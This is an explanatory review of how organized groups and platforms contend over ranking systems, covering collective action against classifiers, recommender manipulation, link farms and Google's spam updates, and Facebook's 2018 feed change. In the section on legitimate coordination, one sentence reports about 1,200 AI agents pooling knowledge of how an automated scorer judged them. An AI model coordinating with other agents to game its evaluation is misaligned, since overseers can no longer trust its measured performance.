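Organizers also have to get people to follow instructions. *Sync or Sink* repeats the résumé experiment with members who use the wrong symbol or put it in the wrong place. When the group made up 0.5% of users, success fell from nearly 100% to below 60% as more members got both the symbol and the label wrong. When the mistakes affected only the text, the group did almost as well as before.

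A group making up 0.25% of users with a 10% error rate outperformed a group of 0.5% with a 40% error rate. The larger group had more members who followed the instructions correctly (0.3% of all users, against 0.225%), so the members who made errors must have reduced the group's effect, probably because the model received similar-looking marks with conflicting labels. An organizer may therefore gain more from giving clear instructions than from recruiting more members.

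Groups can also damage each other without knowing it. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which two groups used different symbols and wanted different labels from the model, so they had no apparent conflict. Each could succeed almost every time on its own, but when both acted at once, success could drop to nearly 25%. The model's tokenizer, which turns text into units for processing, converted both unfamiliar symbols into the same unit. The groups slightly helped each other when they used another pair of symbols that the model could tell apart.

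*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) adds this competition to the bound. For an ideal classifier, it also subtracts the overlap between the groups' marks, multiplied by the combined size of the groups that want a different label and divided by the size of the group in question. Suppose two groups of 1% each use marks that occur in one ordinary item in a thousand. If half of the second group's data also carries the first group's mark and the groups want different labels, the first group's guarantee falls from 90% to 40%. If they want the same label, it stays at 90%. The 2026 framework lets a group calculate such guarantees even if it knows little or nothing about the others, but the less it knows, the weaker the guarantee.

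### Matching what the ranker rewards

The experiments on résumés and cars all concern classifiers. A feed, by contrast, has limited space, so a group that wants to reach outsiders has to push other items out of those outsiders' lists. *CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) simulates this with news, film and music data. In the main experiments, 200 simulated users receive lists of ten recommendations over 30 rounds. The lists are drawn from 1,000 items, 40 of which the coordinated accounts promote. After each round, the ranker learns from everyone's activity before making the next lists.

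Li and colleagues measure the share of ordinary users' slots that the promoted items fill, then subtract the share in a matching run without the coordinated activity. The difference is the group's effect, excluding exposure the items would have had anyway. The table shows this difference in percentage points for accounts that concentrate on shared targets within short periods.

| Data | Random ranking | Popularity ranking | Ranking by popularity, personal match and other signals |
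|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.0 | 2.6 | 8.4 |
| Films | 0.0 | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Music | 0.0 | 47.0 | 39.4 |

The same activity that filled almost half of the listeners' slots under popularity ranking achieved nothing under random ranking. Li and colleagues conclude that coordination works when its pattern matches the signals the ranker rewards. In a further test that supports this, they injected fake profiles into a film recommender that learns from the network of links between users and films. Profiles that rated only the promoted film had almost no effect. Profiles that also rated popular films connected the promoted film to the rest of the network, and these began to work consistently at an injection rate of 25%.

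That rate is far higher than the 0.5% in the résumé experiment, probably largely because the goals differ. Freelancers only had to change predictions for items that carried their mark, whereas the fake profiles had to displace popular films in other people's lists.

*CoSimRec* also found that a fixed amount of coordinated activity had less effect as the number of users grew. This is consistent with the result from Gauthier and colleagues, who let the group grow with the platform. A larger platform is safer from a group of a fixed size but may be less safe from a group that makes up a fixed percentage of its users.

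Penalizing synchronized activity reduced the promoted items' share in all six combinations of dataset and non-random ranker. Making lists more varied often failed because it changed the competing items without lowering the promoted items' scores. But in the simulation, the platform detected synchrony without error, whereas real detectors may misclassify fans or people organizing in an emergency as manipulators. Li and colleagues therefore recommend friction, audits or a search for corroborating evidence over automatic suppression. They measured what simulated users saw and how often those users clicked, liked, commented or shared, but not whether real people would be persuaded.

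### Three forms of coordination

Platforms have had to write rules about coordination that don't ban ordinary organizing. The best known rule covers coordinated inauthentic behaviour, Meta's term for networks that work together to mislead people with false identities. *More Information About Last Week's Takedowns* (Gleicher, 2018) described it more broadly, as people or organizations creating networks of accounts to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy now applies the term only when false identities are central to the operation and the operators try to evade detection or appear authentic. An earlier version also required that the operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate, which would have excluded a purely commercial network.

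Brigading is organized mass voting, commenting or posting aimed at a chosen target. Meta's rule against it covers only repetitive mass behaviour meant to harass or silence people. Mass reporting is the organized abuse of complaint tools to get accounts or content wrongly removed. In *Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report*, Gleicher announced the company's first removals for brigading and mass reporting in late 2021. For brigading, Meta removed a network in Italy and France, linked to an anti-vaccination movement, whose members flooded the posts of doctors, journalists and officials with comments. For mass reporting, it removed a network in Vietnam that filed false complaints against government critics.

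A single operation can combine all three of Meta's categories: coordinated inauthentic behaviour, brigading and mass reporting. Only the first is defined by false identities, and both of the 2021 networks included authentic accounts. A government that runs fifty fake citizen accounts to praise its roads is engaged in coordinated inauthentic behaviour, even if it never attacks anyone. A thousand people who use their own names to drive a doctor off the site are brigading. If they try to do this through the complaint form, they are mass reporting, and the public may never see it.

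### Where legitimate coordination ends

Political campaigns routinely ask supporters to post together, as the researcher Shannon McGregor observed in a passage quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior*. Coordination alone is therefore a poor test of wrongdoing. Three criteria recur in platforms' rules and the debate about them: whether the group deceives anyone, whether it harms third parties, and whether it acts openly.

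Testing for deception has a practical advantage, because a platform can investigate who runs an account without judging the opinions it posts. Facebook had found that content was an unreliable guide to which accounts were deceptive, since deceptive operators reuse genuine posts and real people unknowingly share the operators' memes. But a test of identity misses a mob whose members use their real names, and it catches a driver who organizes under a false name for fear of losing work. It also misses deception about what a signal means. For example, real fans who play a song all night with the sound off distort a chart that treats plays as listening.

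Facebook moved towards the second criterion, harm, in September 2021. The Nation Thailand's *Facebook announces new policy against coordinated social harm* (2021) describes rules for groups that spread misinformation, hate or "social harm" without breaking the rules on authenticity. The company immediately used them to shut down much of a German network that promoted the Querdenken conspiracy theory. But a test of harm covers too much, because promoting one item in a ranking usually pushes another down. *Sync or Sink* cites Taylor Swift fans who, when she released a new recording of *Fearless* in 2021, shared tips for making the old one disappear. Whoever earned money from the old recording stood to lose from this, but few people would call the campaign an abuse.

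The same difficulty is greater with delivery drivers. In the #DeclineNow campaign, DoorDash drivers urged one another to turn down badly paid orders so that DoorDash would have to offer more. If it worked, customers might pay more or wait longer, as they might in any strike. The legality of such action can depend on whether the law treats the drivers as employees or as separate businesses agreeing on prices. If the platform judged the harm itself, it would be ruling on a campaign against its own pay rates.

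When a group is open about its plans, others can discount what it does. If fans publish their plan, for example, a chart's editors can take it into account. But people with little power may need secrecy to organize at all, and announcing a campaign of harassment doesn't make it acceptable. A group may also be open with its members without informing the people who rely on the ranking, since few listeners read the forum where fans post their instructions.

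Users who boost creators they believe an algorithm suppresses are perhaps the hardest case. They use real accounts and often recruit in public, but their clicks don't reflect what they want to watch. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, model a recommender that keeps only the strongest patterns in its data on users' tastes. Suppose it drops every pattern below strength 4. A mainstream taste of strength 10 survives, while a niche taste of strength 3 disappears, and people with that taste get mainstream recommendations. If enough mainstream users click on a niche item to raise its pattern to 5, people with the niche taste start to get recommendations that match it. If the boosters click too much, the system will classify them as fans of the niche item too.

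Under these conditions, some users get better recommendations and nobody gets worse ones. The platform also gains, whether it values accuracy or engagement, even though the users may see their campaign as a protest. Fedorova and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a recommender on data from the book site Goodreads. Readers of niche books got better suggestions, and overall accuracy barely changed. But the simulated campaign enlisted 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books, a share no real movement is likely to reach.

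In the paper's survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. The case for doing this depends on whether the recommender is failing to show the content to people who would want it. If it isn't, these users are pushing unwanted material at people, and the platform can't tell from clicks alone which is happening.

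None of the criteria sorts all these cases well. The clearest cases are actions intended to silence a particular person, which are wrong even if the participants use real names or announce their plans. In other cases, much depends on whether the group misleads people who rely on the signal. The criteria are even harder to apply when the members are software. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarizes an inquiry by the research organizations METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 AI agents pooled what they knew in July 2026, including how an automated scorer judged them.

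### What automation does to the cost of coordinating

Groups have always had trouble with free-riding, where some people enjoy the benefits of an action and leave the work to others. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) traces the idea to the economist Mancur Olson and notes that it also applies to action against algorithms. In Hardt and colleagues' formula, joining is worthwhile only when *S*(α) > *c*/(1 − γ), where *c* is the burden of taking part, *S*(α) is the value of success to a member, and γ is the fraction of that value outsiders get anyway.

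Suppose outsiders get 80% of the benefit that members get, and taking part costs a member 10% of the full benefit. Joining is worthwhile only if the group succeeds more than 50% of the time, so somebody has to persuade or pay the early members. If software that posts on members' behalf cuts the cost to 1%, the threshold falls to 5%. With a mark that occurs in one item in a thousand, the guaranteed success rate passes 5% when the group's share is about 0.1%, and 50% when it is about 0.2%. The software could therefore let a group start growing without subsidy at roughly half the size it would otherwise need.

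An operator who runs all the accounts has no members to persuade. The bound on success is the same whether 10,000 people supply a given share of the data or one person supplies it with 10,000 automated accounts. Software follows instructions more exactly than volunteers, so it should avoid most of the mistakes that made the larger group fail in *Sync or Sink*. An operator who can generate different wording for every account can also fake agreement among people who don't exist.

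The operator still has to obtain accounts that the platform accepts, and loses them if the platform detects the network. Automated accounts that act at the same moment are easy to spot. Spreading their actions out makes them harder to detect, but it may also weaken the burst of activity that would raise content in a popularity-based ranking.

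## Web search: links, content and ranking updates

Web search provides the longest record of organized groups adapting to a ranking system. Google has changed its ranking signals many times since the late 1990s, and each time people who work in search engine optimization (SEO), or changing pages so that they rank higher, have looked for ways to respond. Google announces its larger updates and anyone can inspect the search results, so outsiders can follow these changes and responses more closely than they can on a social feed.

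### Ranking by links

Early search engines mostly compared the words in a query with the words on a page, so a seller could rise by repeating them. In 1998 Sergey Brin and Larry Page, the graduate students who founded Google, published PageRank, which treats a link as a vote and gives more weight to votes from pages that have many votes themselves. People made links for their own readers, which made links a good proxy for a page's worth. The original formula gives page *p* the score

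*PR*(*p*) = 0.15 + 0.85 × Σ *PR*(*q*)/*L*(*q*)

where the sum covers every page *q* that links to *p*, and *L*(*q*) is the number of links on *q*. Each page gets 0.15 for existing, and divides 85% of its own score equally among the pages it links to.

In a hypothetical web of four pages, a newspaper links to a library and a baking guide, and both link back to it. A flour shop links to the guide, but no page links to the shop. The shop's owner then deletes the shop's link to the guide and builds ten new pages that all link to the shop. In the last column, the shop also links back to the ten pages.

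| Page | Before | Ten pages link to the shop | The shop links back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 1.85 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Baking guide | 1.06 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Library | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Flour shop | 0.15 | 1.43 | 5.14 |

The shop ends up with three and a half times the newspaper's score, although no outside page links to it. Each new page passes on most of its 0.15, and once the shop links back, the score keeps circulating inside the group. A group of pages built for this purpose is called a link farm.

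The farm depends on the 0.15 that anyone can get by making a page. In 2004 researchers at Stanford and Yahoo proposed TrustRank, which gives a starting score only to sites that people have checked. The whole farm in the example would score zero under TrustRank, because no trusted page leads to it. To get around such a defence, spammers need links from real sites, so they buy them, post them in comment sections or break into other people's websites to add them. *GEOHunter* (2026) lists studies of several such operations, including botnets that promote pages and private blog networks, which are groups of blogs run to supply links.

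Google also used the text of a link to judge what the linked page was about, so a group could make a page rank for a phrase it never used. In the best-known "Google bomb", in 2003, bloggers linked the words "miserable failure" to the White House biography of George W. Bush until it became the top result for that phrase. A small group was enough because few other links used the phrase. Google was reluctant to edit results by hand, and in January 2007 it introduced an automatic fix, after which the search mostly returned discussions of the prank.

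### Panda, Penguin and the fear of sabotage

By 2010 the bigger complaint was about content farms, companies that paid writers very little for articles on whatever people were searching for. Google responded in February 2011 with a ranking update called Panda. Google had asked human testers whether they would trust various sites, for example with their credit card details, and built a classifier to match their answers. Panda noticeably changed results for about 12% of American queries.

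Because Panda rated whole sites, weak pages could lower the rankings of good ones. Many owners deleted their thinnest pages, which improved their sites. HubPages, which hosted articles by thousands of authors, moved each author to a separate subdomain and reported that traffic to some subdomains recovered. The move didn't improve the articles, but it wasn't clearly gaming the rankings, since it stopped Google from judging careful authors by other authors' work.

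Google's Penguin update, launched in April 2012, lowered the rank of sites with manipulative links. Site owners who had paid for links asked webmasters to remove them, and some webmasters charged a fee. Owners also began to fear "negative SEO", in which a competitor points bad links at a site to get it penalized.

Suppose a link campaign costs $100, is worth $1,000 to the site if Google misses it, and has a 60% chance of detection. If Google only ignores the links it detects, the campaign makes an average profit of $300. If Google also imposes a penalty that costs the site $1,000, the campaign loses an average of $300, which deters the site from running it. But a saboteur who buys links to a rival's site wants them to be detected, and can choose links so crude that Google detects them 95% of the time. The $100 campaign then does an average of $900 in net damage to the rival.

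In October 2012 Google released the disavow tool, which lets site owners upload a list of links for Google to ignore. Google maintained that sabotage through links rarely succeeded. Outsiders had difficulty checking this, because a site that drops in the rankings after an update may have several problems at once. The tool also left innocent owners to audit links they had never asked for.

In September 2016 Google rebuilt Penguin so that it mostly discounts bad links instead of demoting the site they point to. This removes most of a saboteur's ability to hurt another site's ranking by pointing bad links at it. It also makes buying links less risky, so Google continued to have human reviewers penalize sites in serious cases.

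### Mass-produced pages and rented reputations

Google announced three more spam policies on 5 March 2024, none mainly about links. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) defines scaled content abuse as producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or software write them. An older rule covered only automatically generated text, but it is not always clear whether software wrote a low-quality page. Expired domain abuse means buying a lapsed domain to exploit its reputation, for example by putting casino pages on a former medical site's domain. Site reputation abuse, also called parasite SEO, means placing third-party pages on an established site so that its reputation helps them rank.

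Each definition depends on the publisher's purpose and on whether readers get anything of value. For example, Google accepts a new, original site at an old address and sponsored articles written for a newspaper's regular readers. *Competitive Search* (Kurland and Tennenholtz, 2022) similarly distinguishes "white hat" SEO, meaning legitimate changes to a page, from "black hat" SEO, which harms the search system. Unlike a clear title, which helps readers and raises a page's rank, a thousand near-identical pages about discount codes only raise rank. But Google can't observe motives, so it must infer them from how a page looks and who produced it.

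The site reputation policy took effect on 5 May 2024. Google enforced it through manual actions, which are penalties that a human reviewer applies to all or part of a site. At first, a newspaper could keep a coupon section if its own staff were closely involved in producing it. In November 2024, Google widened the policy so that staff involvement no longer exempted such a section.

Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) warns that publishers who move penalized pages elsewhere on the same domain risk action against the whole site, so repeating HubPages' solution could make matters worse. However, moving the pages to a different established site does clear the original site.

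Google extended enforcement of its site reputation abuse policy to Europe in January 2025. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To Europe* relayed reports that coupon sections had dropped sharply and that nearly all the sections outside firms ran for publishers had disappeared from Italian results. Days later, the same outlet's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To German Sites* (2025) reported that newspaper pages no longer filled the top results of a German search for coupon codes. The penalties evidently worked on the pages they targeted, but the reports don't show whether shoppers then found better coupons.

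Publishers objected that sponsored sections and affiliate reviews, which earn a commission when readers buy, are ordinary sources of income. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, a law that restricts how the largest platforms treat other businesses. Google called the investigation misguided but faced a possible fine of up to 10% of its global turnover (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*).

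Google partly gave way, and since 30 August 2026 manual actions under the policy have not affected what people in the European Economic Area see. They still apply elsewhere, so the same page can rank differently in Munich and Zurich. However, Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) adds that its systems may separate the affected section from the rest of the site, so that it eventually ranks on its own. A coupon company that rents space on a European newspaper's site could therefore still lose the advantage it is paying for, but more slowly. Google also agreed to let some sites take disputes to mediation. The Commission welcomed the change and plans to monitor it, according to InternetUA's *Google пішла на поступки ЄС через політику боротьби зі спамом* (2026).

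### How long the updates helped

*Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), by Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, is the most detailed independent measurement of ranking updates, though it uses data from before the 2024 policies. The researchers tracked 7,392 searches such as "best headphones" and "best anvils" on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Google, which they reached through the private front end Startpage. After a first collection in August 2022, they saved the top 20 results about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023, a period with eleven substantial Google updates. For comparison, they ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a research engine that uses a simple text-matching formula on a fixed collection of 200 million pages.

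| | Google | Bing | DuckDuckGo | ChatNoir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results with affiliate links | 29% | 42% | 41% | 18% |
| Most frequent sites classed as spam | 9% | 23% | 31% | 3% |

Only 2.35% of all pages in ChatNoir's collection had affiliate links. Comparing search results with that figure exaggerates the problem, since the searches asked for reviews and only about 7% of the pages in the collection were reviews. Higher-ranked results had, on average, more affiliate links and more repetitive text, which is a better reason for concern. These averages over millions of results can't predict where a single page will rank or prove that the links raised it.

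Spam sites often disappeared from Google's results immediately after an update or within the two weeks that a rollout usually takes. The number of affiliate links on the most heavily linked pages fell sharply after September 2022, and again in February and April 2023. Affiliate pages slowly recovered over the few months between updates, but not fully, and Google ended the year with somewhat less affiliate spam than it started with.

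Bevendorff and colleagues' data support a milder conclusion than their statement, repeated in press coverage, that search engines "seem to lose the cat-and-mouse game". Google had a much smaller share of spam sites than Bing or DuckDuckGo. Most of the spam sites they identified were defunct by the last collection, so the operators had only a short time to recover their costs. Bing's most heavily linked pages lost almost 70% of their affiliate links between February and August 2023, and the researchers suggest that Google's updates may have caused this indirectly by putting spam sites out of business. A rebound after an update doesn't show that the update failed, because spam might have kept rising without it.

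Google complained to Fast Company Middle East that the study looked only "narrowly at product review content". The criticism is fair, since commissions make product reviews especially vulnerable, which is why the researchers chose them. One year of data also can't show whether Google is worse than it was a decade ago. But vocabulary became less varied on all three engines during the study, which suggests that removing affiliate spam did not make the remaining pages better written.

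Later evidence is more limited. Google expected its March 2024 update and earlier efforts to cut low-quality, unoriginal content by 40%, according to a statement quoted in Wordtracker's *Google is rolling out the March 2024 core and spam updates*, but the figure came from Google's own evaluations. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) found that three core updates and two spam updates had no large effect on the average quality of the domains returned for the queries it studied. Only 35.7% of the pages returned for a typical query in October 2023 were still there in March 2024. Results can evidently change a lot without their average quality changing much, although quality may have changed for particular kinds of query.

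Independent measurement of search rankings may be getting harder. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade-press reports that since September 2026 Google has been showing altered results to suspected rank trackers, the programs marketers use to check their positions. The altered pages reportedly made up 8% of one tracker's data, while the SEO software company Ahrefs estimated 5% to 20%, depending on the provider. If the reports are right, marketers will find it harder to see which tricks work, but the altered results could also mislead researchers who collect search data automatically.

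### When honest authors compete

Spam filters don't solve every problem that competition for rank creates. Most search engines are based on the probability ranking principle, which means ranking pages from most to least likely to be relevant. This is the best policy for a fixed set of pages under fairly mild conditions, but Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017) prove in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* that it can stop being the best once authors rewrite their pages in response to the ranking.

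Two baking sites can illustrate their model. Suppose 70% of searches are about sourdough and 30% are about gluten-free bread. A page on one topic gives a reader looking for that topic a value of 1. A page covering both gives either reader only 0.8, because they have to hunt for the relevant part. A site earns the value readers get from it when it ranks first. If one site writes only about sourdough, the other site's options are worth the following.

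| What the site covers | Most relevant page first | Random choice among pages on the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Sourdough only | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Gluten-free only | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.24 | 0.52 |

Under relevance ranking, a page that covers both topics, sourdough and gluten-free, always loses the sourdough searches to a page that covers only sourdough. Each site does best by writing only about sourdough, whatever its rival does, so both do, and the gluten-free searches go unanswered. The average reader gets 0.7. If the engine instead picks at random among pages that cover the searched topic, both sites end up covering both topics, because each then earns 0.40 and would earn 0.35 by switching to sourdough alone. The average reader then gets 0.8, even though the engine no longer favours the most focused page.

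Whether relevance ranking falls short depends on the model's assumptions. Ben Basat and colleagues prove that no ranking rule could serve readers better than relevance ranking does when there are two equally skilled authors, two topics, and each page can cover only one topic. Relevance ranking is also optimal when pages that cover two topics are of little use to readers. It can fall short if authors write better on some topics than others.

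Randomness may also reduce stability. Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz prove in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* that when authors keep making changes that benefit them, ranking by relevance always leads to a point where nobody wants to change further, while some other ranking rules may not.

The baking example also assumes that the engine has exact information about what each page covers and that authors profit only when readers benefit. The second assumption is false for spammers. The theorem therefore shows a drawback of ranking by relevance when authors are honest, but it doesn't show that Google would do better to shuffle its results.

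Experiments with real authors point to a related loss of variety. Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information retrieval meets game theory*, ran the earliest of these ranking competitions, in which students repeatedly edited short documents to rank higher for a query. The students didn't know the ranking formula and saw only the last ranking and their rivals' texts. They mainly imitated whatever had ranked first, and the researchers showed that this is a sensible strategy in theory. Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking-Incentivized Document Manipulations for Multiple Queries*, had authors compete on several queries at once. The competitors still copied, though somewhat less when they could use generative AI. Kurland and Tennenholtz warn that copying could spread misinformation if a false page reaches the top.

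Student competitions are slow, and researchers have to run a new one for every change to the ranker. *LEMSS* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced the students with small language models, mainly Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Four or five copies of one model, each with a different persona, competed on 30 queries for 30 rounds. *LEMSS* compared the four-player games with an earlier competition in which four students played seven rounds.

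The models' documents were more alike than the students', although the Llama models copied outright only slightly more than the students did. After seven rounds, an average of 3.8 of the four student documents were still unique, compared with 3.6 to 3.75 for the Llama models. Copying was far more common in games with five Gemma players, which settled at about 2.5 unique documents. The choice of model affected the competition more than the prompt or the ranking formula did, though telling the models not to copy helped a little.

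On average, 2.3 to 2.7 of three human judges considered the models' top-ranked documents free of spam and keyword stuffing, compared with about 2.1 for the students' documents. The models' documents were slightly less relevant. A more uniform set of results can therefore look cleaner page by page, and a filter that judges each page separately would miss the loss of variety.

Some of the similarity probably comes from the design, because every player in a game used the same model. Websites might differ more if they use different models, but those that rely on the same popular chatbot might behave much like the simulation. The players were also fairly weak competitors, since they learned about the ranker only from examples in their prompts. *RLRF* (2025) trained language-model authors on a ranker's feedback, and these outperformed authors that were only prompted.

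## Social feeds: changing what counts as engagement

A social feed ranks posts largely by predicted reactions, so a group can gain from a ranking change either by writing posts that provoke the reactions the feed now favours or by supplying those reactions itself. Facebook's 2018 overhaul of its News Feed is the best-documented case of the first approach. Instagram users who trade likes, and networks that push slogans onto Twitter's list of trending topics, take the second approach.

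### Meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family over professionally made content. He cited research that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being, and predicted that users would spend less time on the site. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation of internal documents, Hagey and Horwitz found that Facebook also made the change because staff feared that users would eventually leave. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and for years people had been posting less about their own lives. Staff never worked out why.

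Facebook called the new objective "meaningful social interactions" and measured it in points. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text was worth 5, and a significant comment or reshare was worth 30. Multipliers adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

Suppose a party's photograph of a new playground gets 200 likes, while its attack on a rival gets 20 likes, 10 angry reactions and 8 long comments. If a like earns 1 point, an angry reaction 5 and a long comment 30, the photograph scores 200 and the attack 310 before any multipliers, although far fewer people responded to the attack.

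The change partly did what Facebook wanted. In tests in August 2018, time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. People also found posts shared by close connections more meaningful. But in Facebook's repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

### What parties and publishers told Facebook

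In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported what political parties in Europe had told the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative, and explicitly attributed this to the new ranking. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The parties claimed they tried to avoid such attacks, but that in the end "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties also said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

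Publishers complained too. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook about a BuzzFeed list of things white people are supposedly guilty of saying. The list had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while the company's news videos and articles about animals struggled. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or underperform. BuzzFeed also had a commercial reason to object, because its traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year.

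Some stories spread widely with little strategy behind them. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change* (2019) reported that the most-shared story of early 2019 was a 121-word item about a sex offender who might be near Waco, Texas. The headline said "in our area", and many people elsewhere apparently took it for local news.

### Fixes adopted and refused

In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who neither know nor follow the original poster. Colleagues later focused on a term in Facebook's ranking formula that ranked a post higher if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on or share it. Early tests showed that reducing this term for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020.

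Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions, the metric that had caused the problem.

Facebook lowered the weight of an angry reaction in stages from 5 to zero by October 2020, according to a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021). If the other points stayed the same, the attack in the example would drop from 310 points to 260 and still score higher than the photograph, because most of its points come from comments. A year later, the social media chief of Confederation, a far-right Polish party whose posts generally did well on Facebook, had not noticed much difference. In August 2021, Facebook announced wider tests of a feed that put less emphasis on predicted comments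 and shares for political posts.

### Did the parties change, or the feed?

Attacks can fill more of a feed because parties post more of them or because the ranker shows more of the ones parties were already posting. Suppose a party posts 100 times a month and each post reaches 1,000 people. If a new ranking triples the reach of attacks, each attack will reach 3,000 people, even if the party's 100 posts include no more attacks than before.

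| | Attacks posted | Total views | Share of views that go to attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old ranking | 50 | 100,000 | 50% |
| New ranking, same posts | 50 | 200,000 | 75% |
| New ranking, party adapts | 80 | 260,000 | 92% |

Readers see many more attacks even if the party changes nothing, so you can't tell from a list of the most popular posts whether the party adapted. It does have a reason to, because adapting brings it another 60,000 views.

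Finding out whether parties adapted requires examining everything they posted, which Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, did for the official pages of Poland's major parties. He found that negative posts were more likely to be widely shared after 2018, which suggests the ranker or the audience had changed. But Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had already turned negative in 2015, when it lost power, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. These findings don't contradict Facebook's report, which didn't name the party whose posts became 80% negative. Batorski also couldn't cover the unofficial pages, where much of the political conflict took place. Still, his findings make it unlikely that the new ranking pushed every party in the same direction.

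The Spanish figures are harder to interpret. Insults and threats on public pages about politics rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began before the ranking change, just after the clashes over Catalan independence.

In *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022) compared the Facebook pages of local Republican and Democratic parties in the United States. Republican posts began to get far more engagement in the autumn of 2018. In the first half of 2019 people shared them 1,684,586 times, about twice as often as Democratic posts, according to Miami University's *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility* (2022). The number of posts can't explain the gap, because Democrats posted more often, but a change in what Republicans wrote might explain it.

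Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that Reuning, one of the researchers, acknowledged that nobody could identify the cause without seeing the algorithm. Meta called the finding "implausible" because the 2018 change had reduced public content such as party posts, and the trend coincided with a divisive election cycle. The first objection is weak, since a feed can show less party content overall and still favour one kind of party post. The second is better, because the increase came months after the announcement and around the midterm elections. But the researchers found no similar increase on Twitter, which the election should have affected too.

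A third possibility is that users changed their behaviour. Shaw's *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement* studied 35 American news outlets from January 2017 to January 2019. The new ranking favoured reshares from people close to the reader, who tend to hold similar views. In Shaw's model, people then share dubious stories more readily because fewer of those who see the stories will object. For each 1% increase in this clustering of like-minded users, the engagement advantage of unreliable outlets over reliable ones rose by 0.41%. Facebook began boosting trusted news sources at the same time, but that should have reduced the advantage.

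Shaw scored each outlet's reliability once, mostly from a 2017 survey, so the result doesn't depend on outlets becoming less reliable. The study relies on data from Facebook, and Columbia Journalism Review's *Journal series reveals concerns, inaction at Facebook* (2021) reports that an earlier release from the same research programme had accidentally left out about half of American users.

*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) covers more than six million news links from 2017 to 2020 and finds that the 2018 change fits the rise in polarized engagement. It finds the patterns harder to explain after Facebook reduced the weights on engagement, especially for reshares, in 2020. Its authors told Catalan News (*UPF study finds increase in ideological polarization and biased or false news*) that they could not establish a direct causal link.

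Facebook made a smaller change in December 2017, when it demoted "engagement bait", posts that goad people into liking, voting or sharing. Chiou and Tucker (2025), in *Algorithms and Online News*, came closest to measuring how producers responded. They compared visits to 136 news sites from Facebook with visits from Twitter. Visits from Facebook fell by about 14% relative to Twitter, though the statistical evidence for this average is weak. The loss was concentrated among the newest quarter of the sites. Sites that were good at search engine optimization recovered by January, while the others did not. Chiou and Tucker suggest that the sites that recovered had replaced the bait with something equally effective or found new ways to game the feed, but they did not examine the posts.

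They found no measurable effect from the friends-and-family change, but their estimate is imprecise and compatible with anything from a fall of about 19% to a rise of about 14%. Their data also end in March 2018, well before most of the complaints from parties and publishers.

Facebook's general defence was "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." In Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, a spokesperson said that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a good answer to anyone who blames Facebook for polarization as a whole. The internal memos contained a narrower claim, that the new ranking rewarded outrage and that some publishers and parties supplied it. This could be true even if polarization has other causes. There is fairly strong evidence that different posts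 succeeded after 2018. The evidence that parties changed what they wrote comes mostly from what they told Facebook, although parties in several countries described the same incentive.

### Feed changes since 2020

Later studies measure audiences more often than producers. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* summarizes three experiments that altered consenting users' feeds for three months. The changes strongly affected what people saw and how much they engaged, but had no notable effect on their political attitudes. Meta's own later changes greatly reduced the visibility of news, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), which uses nearly a decade of data on users' reactions to news.

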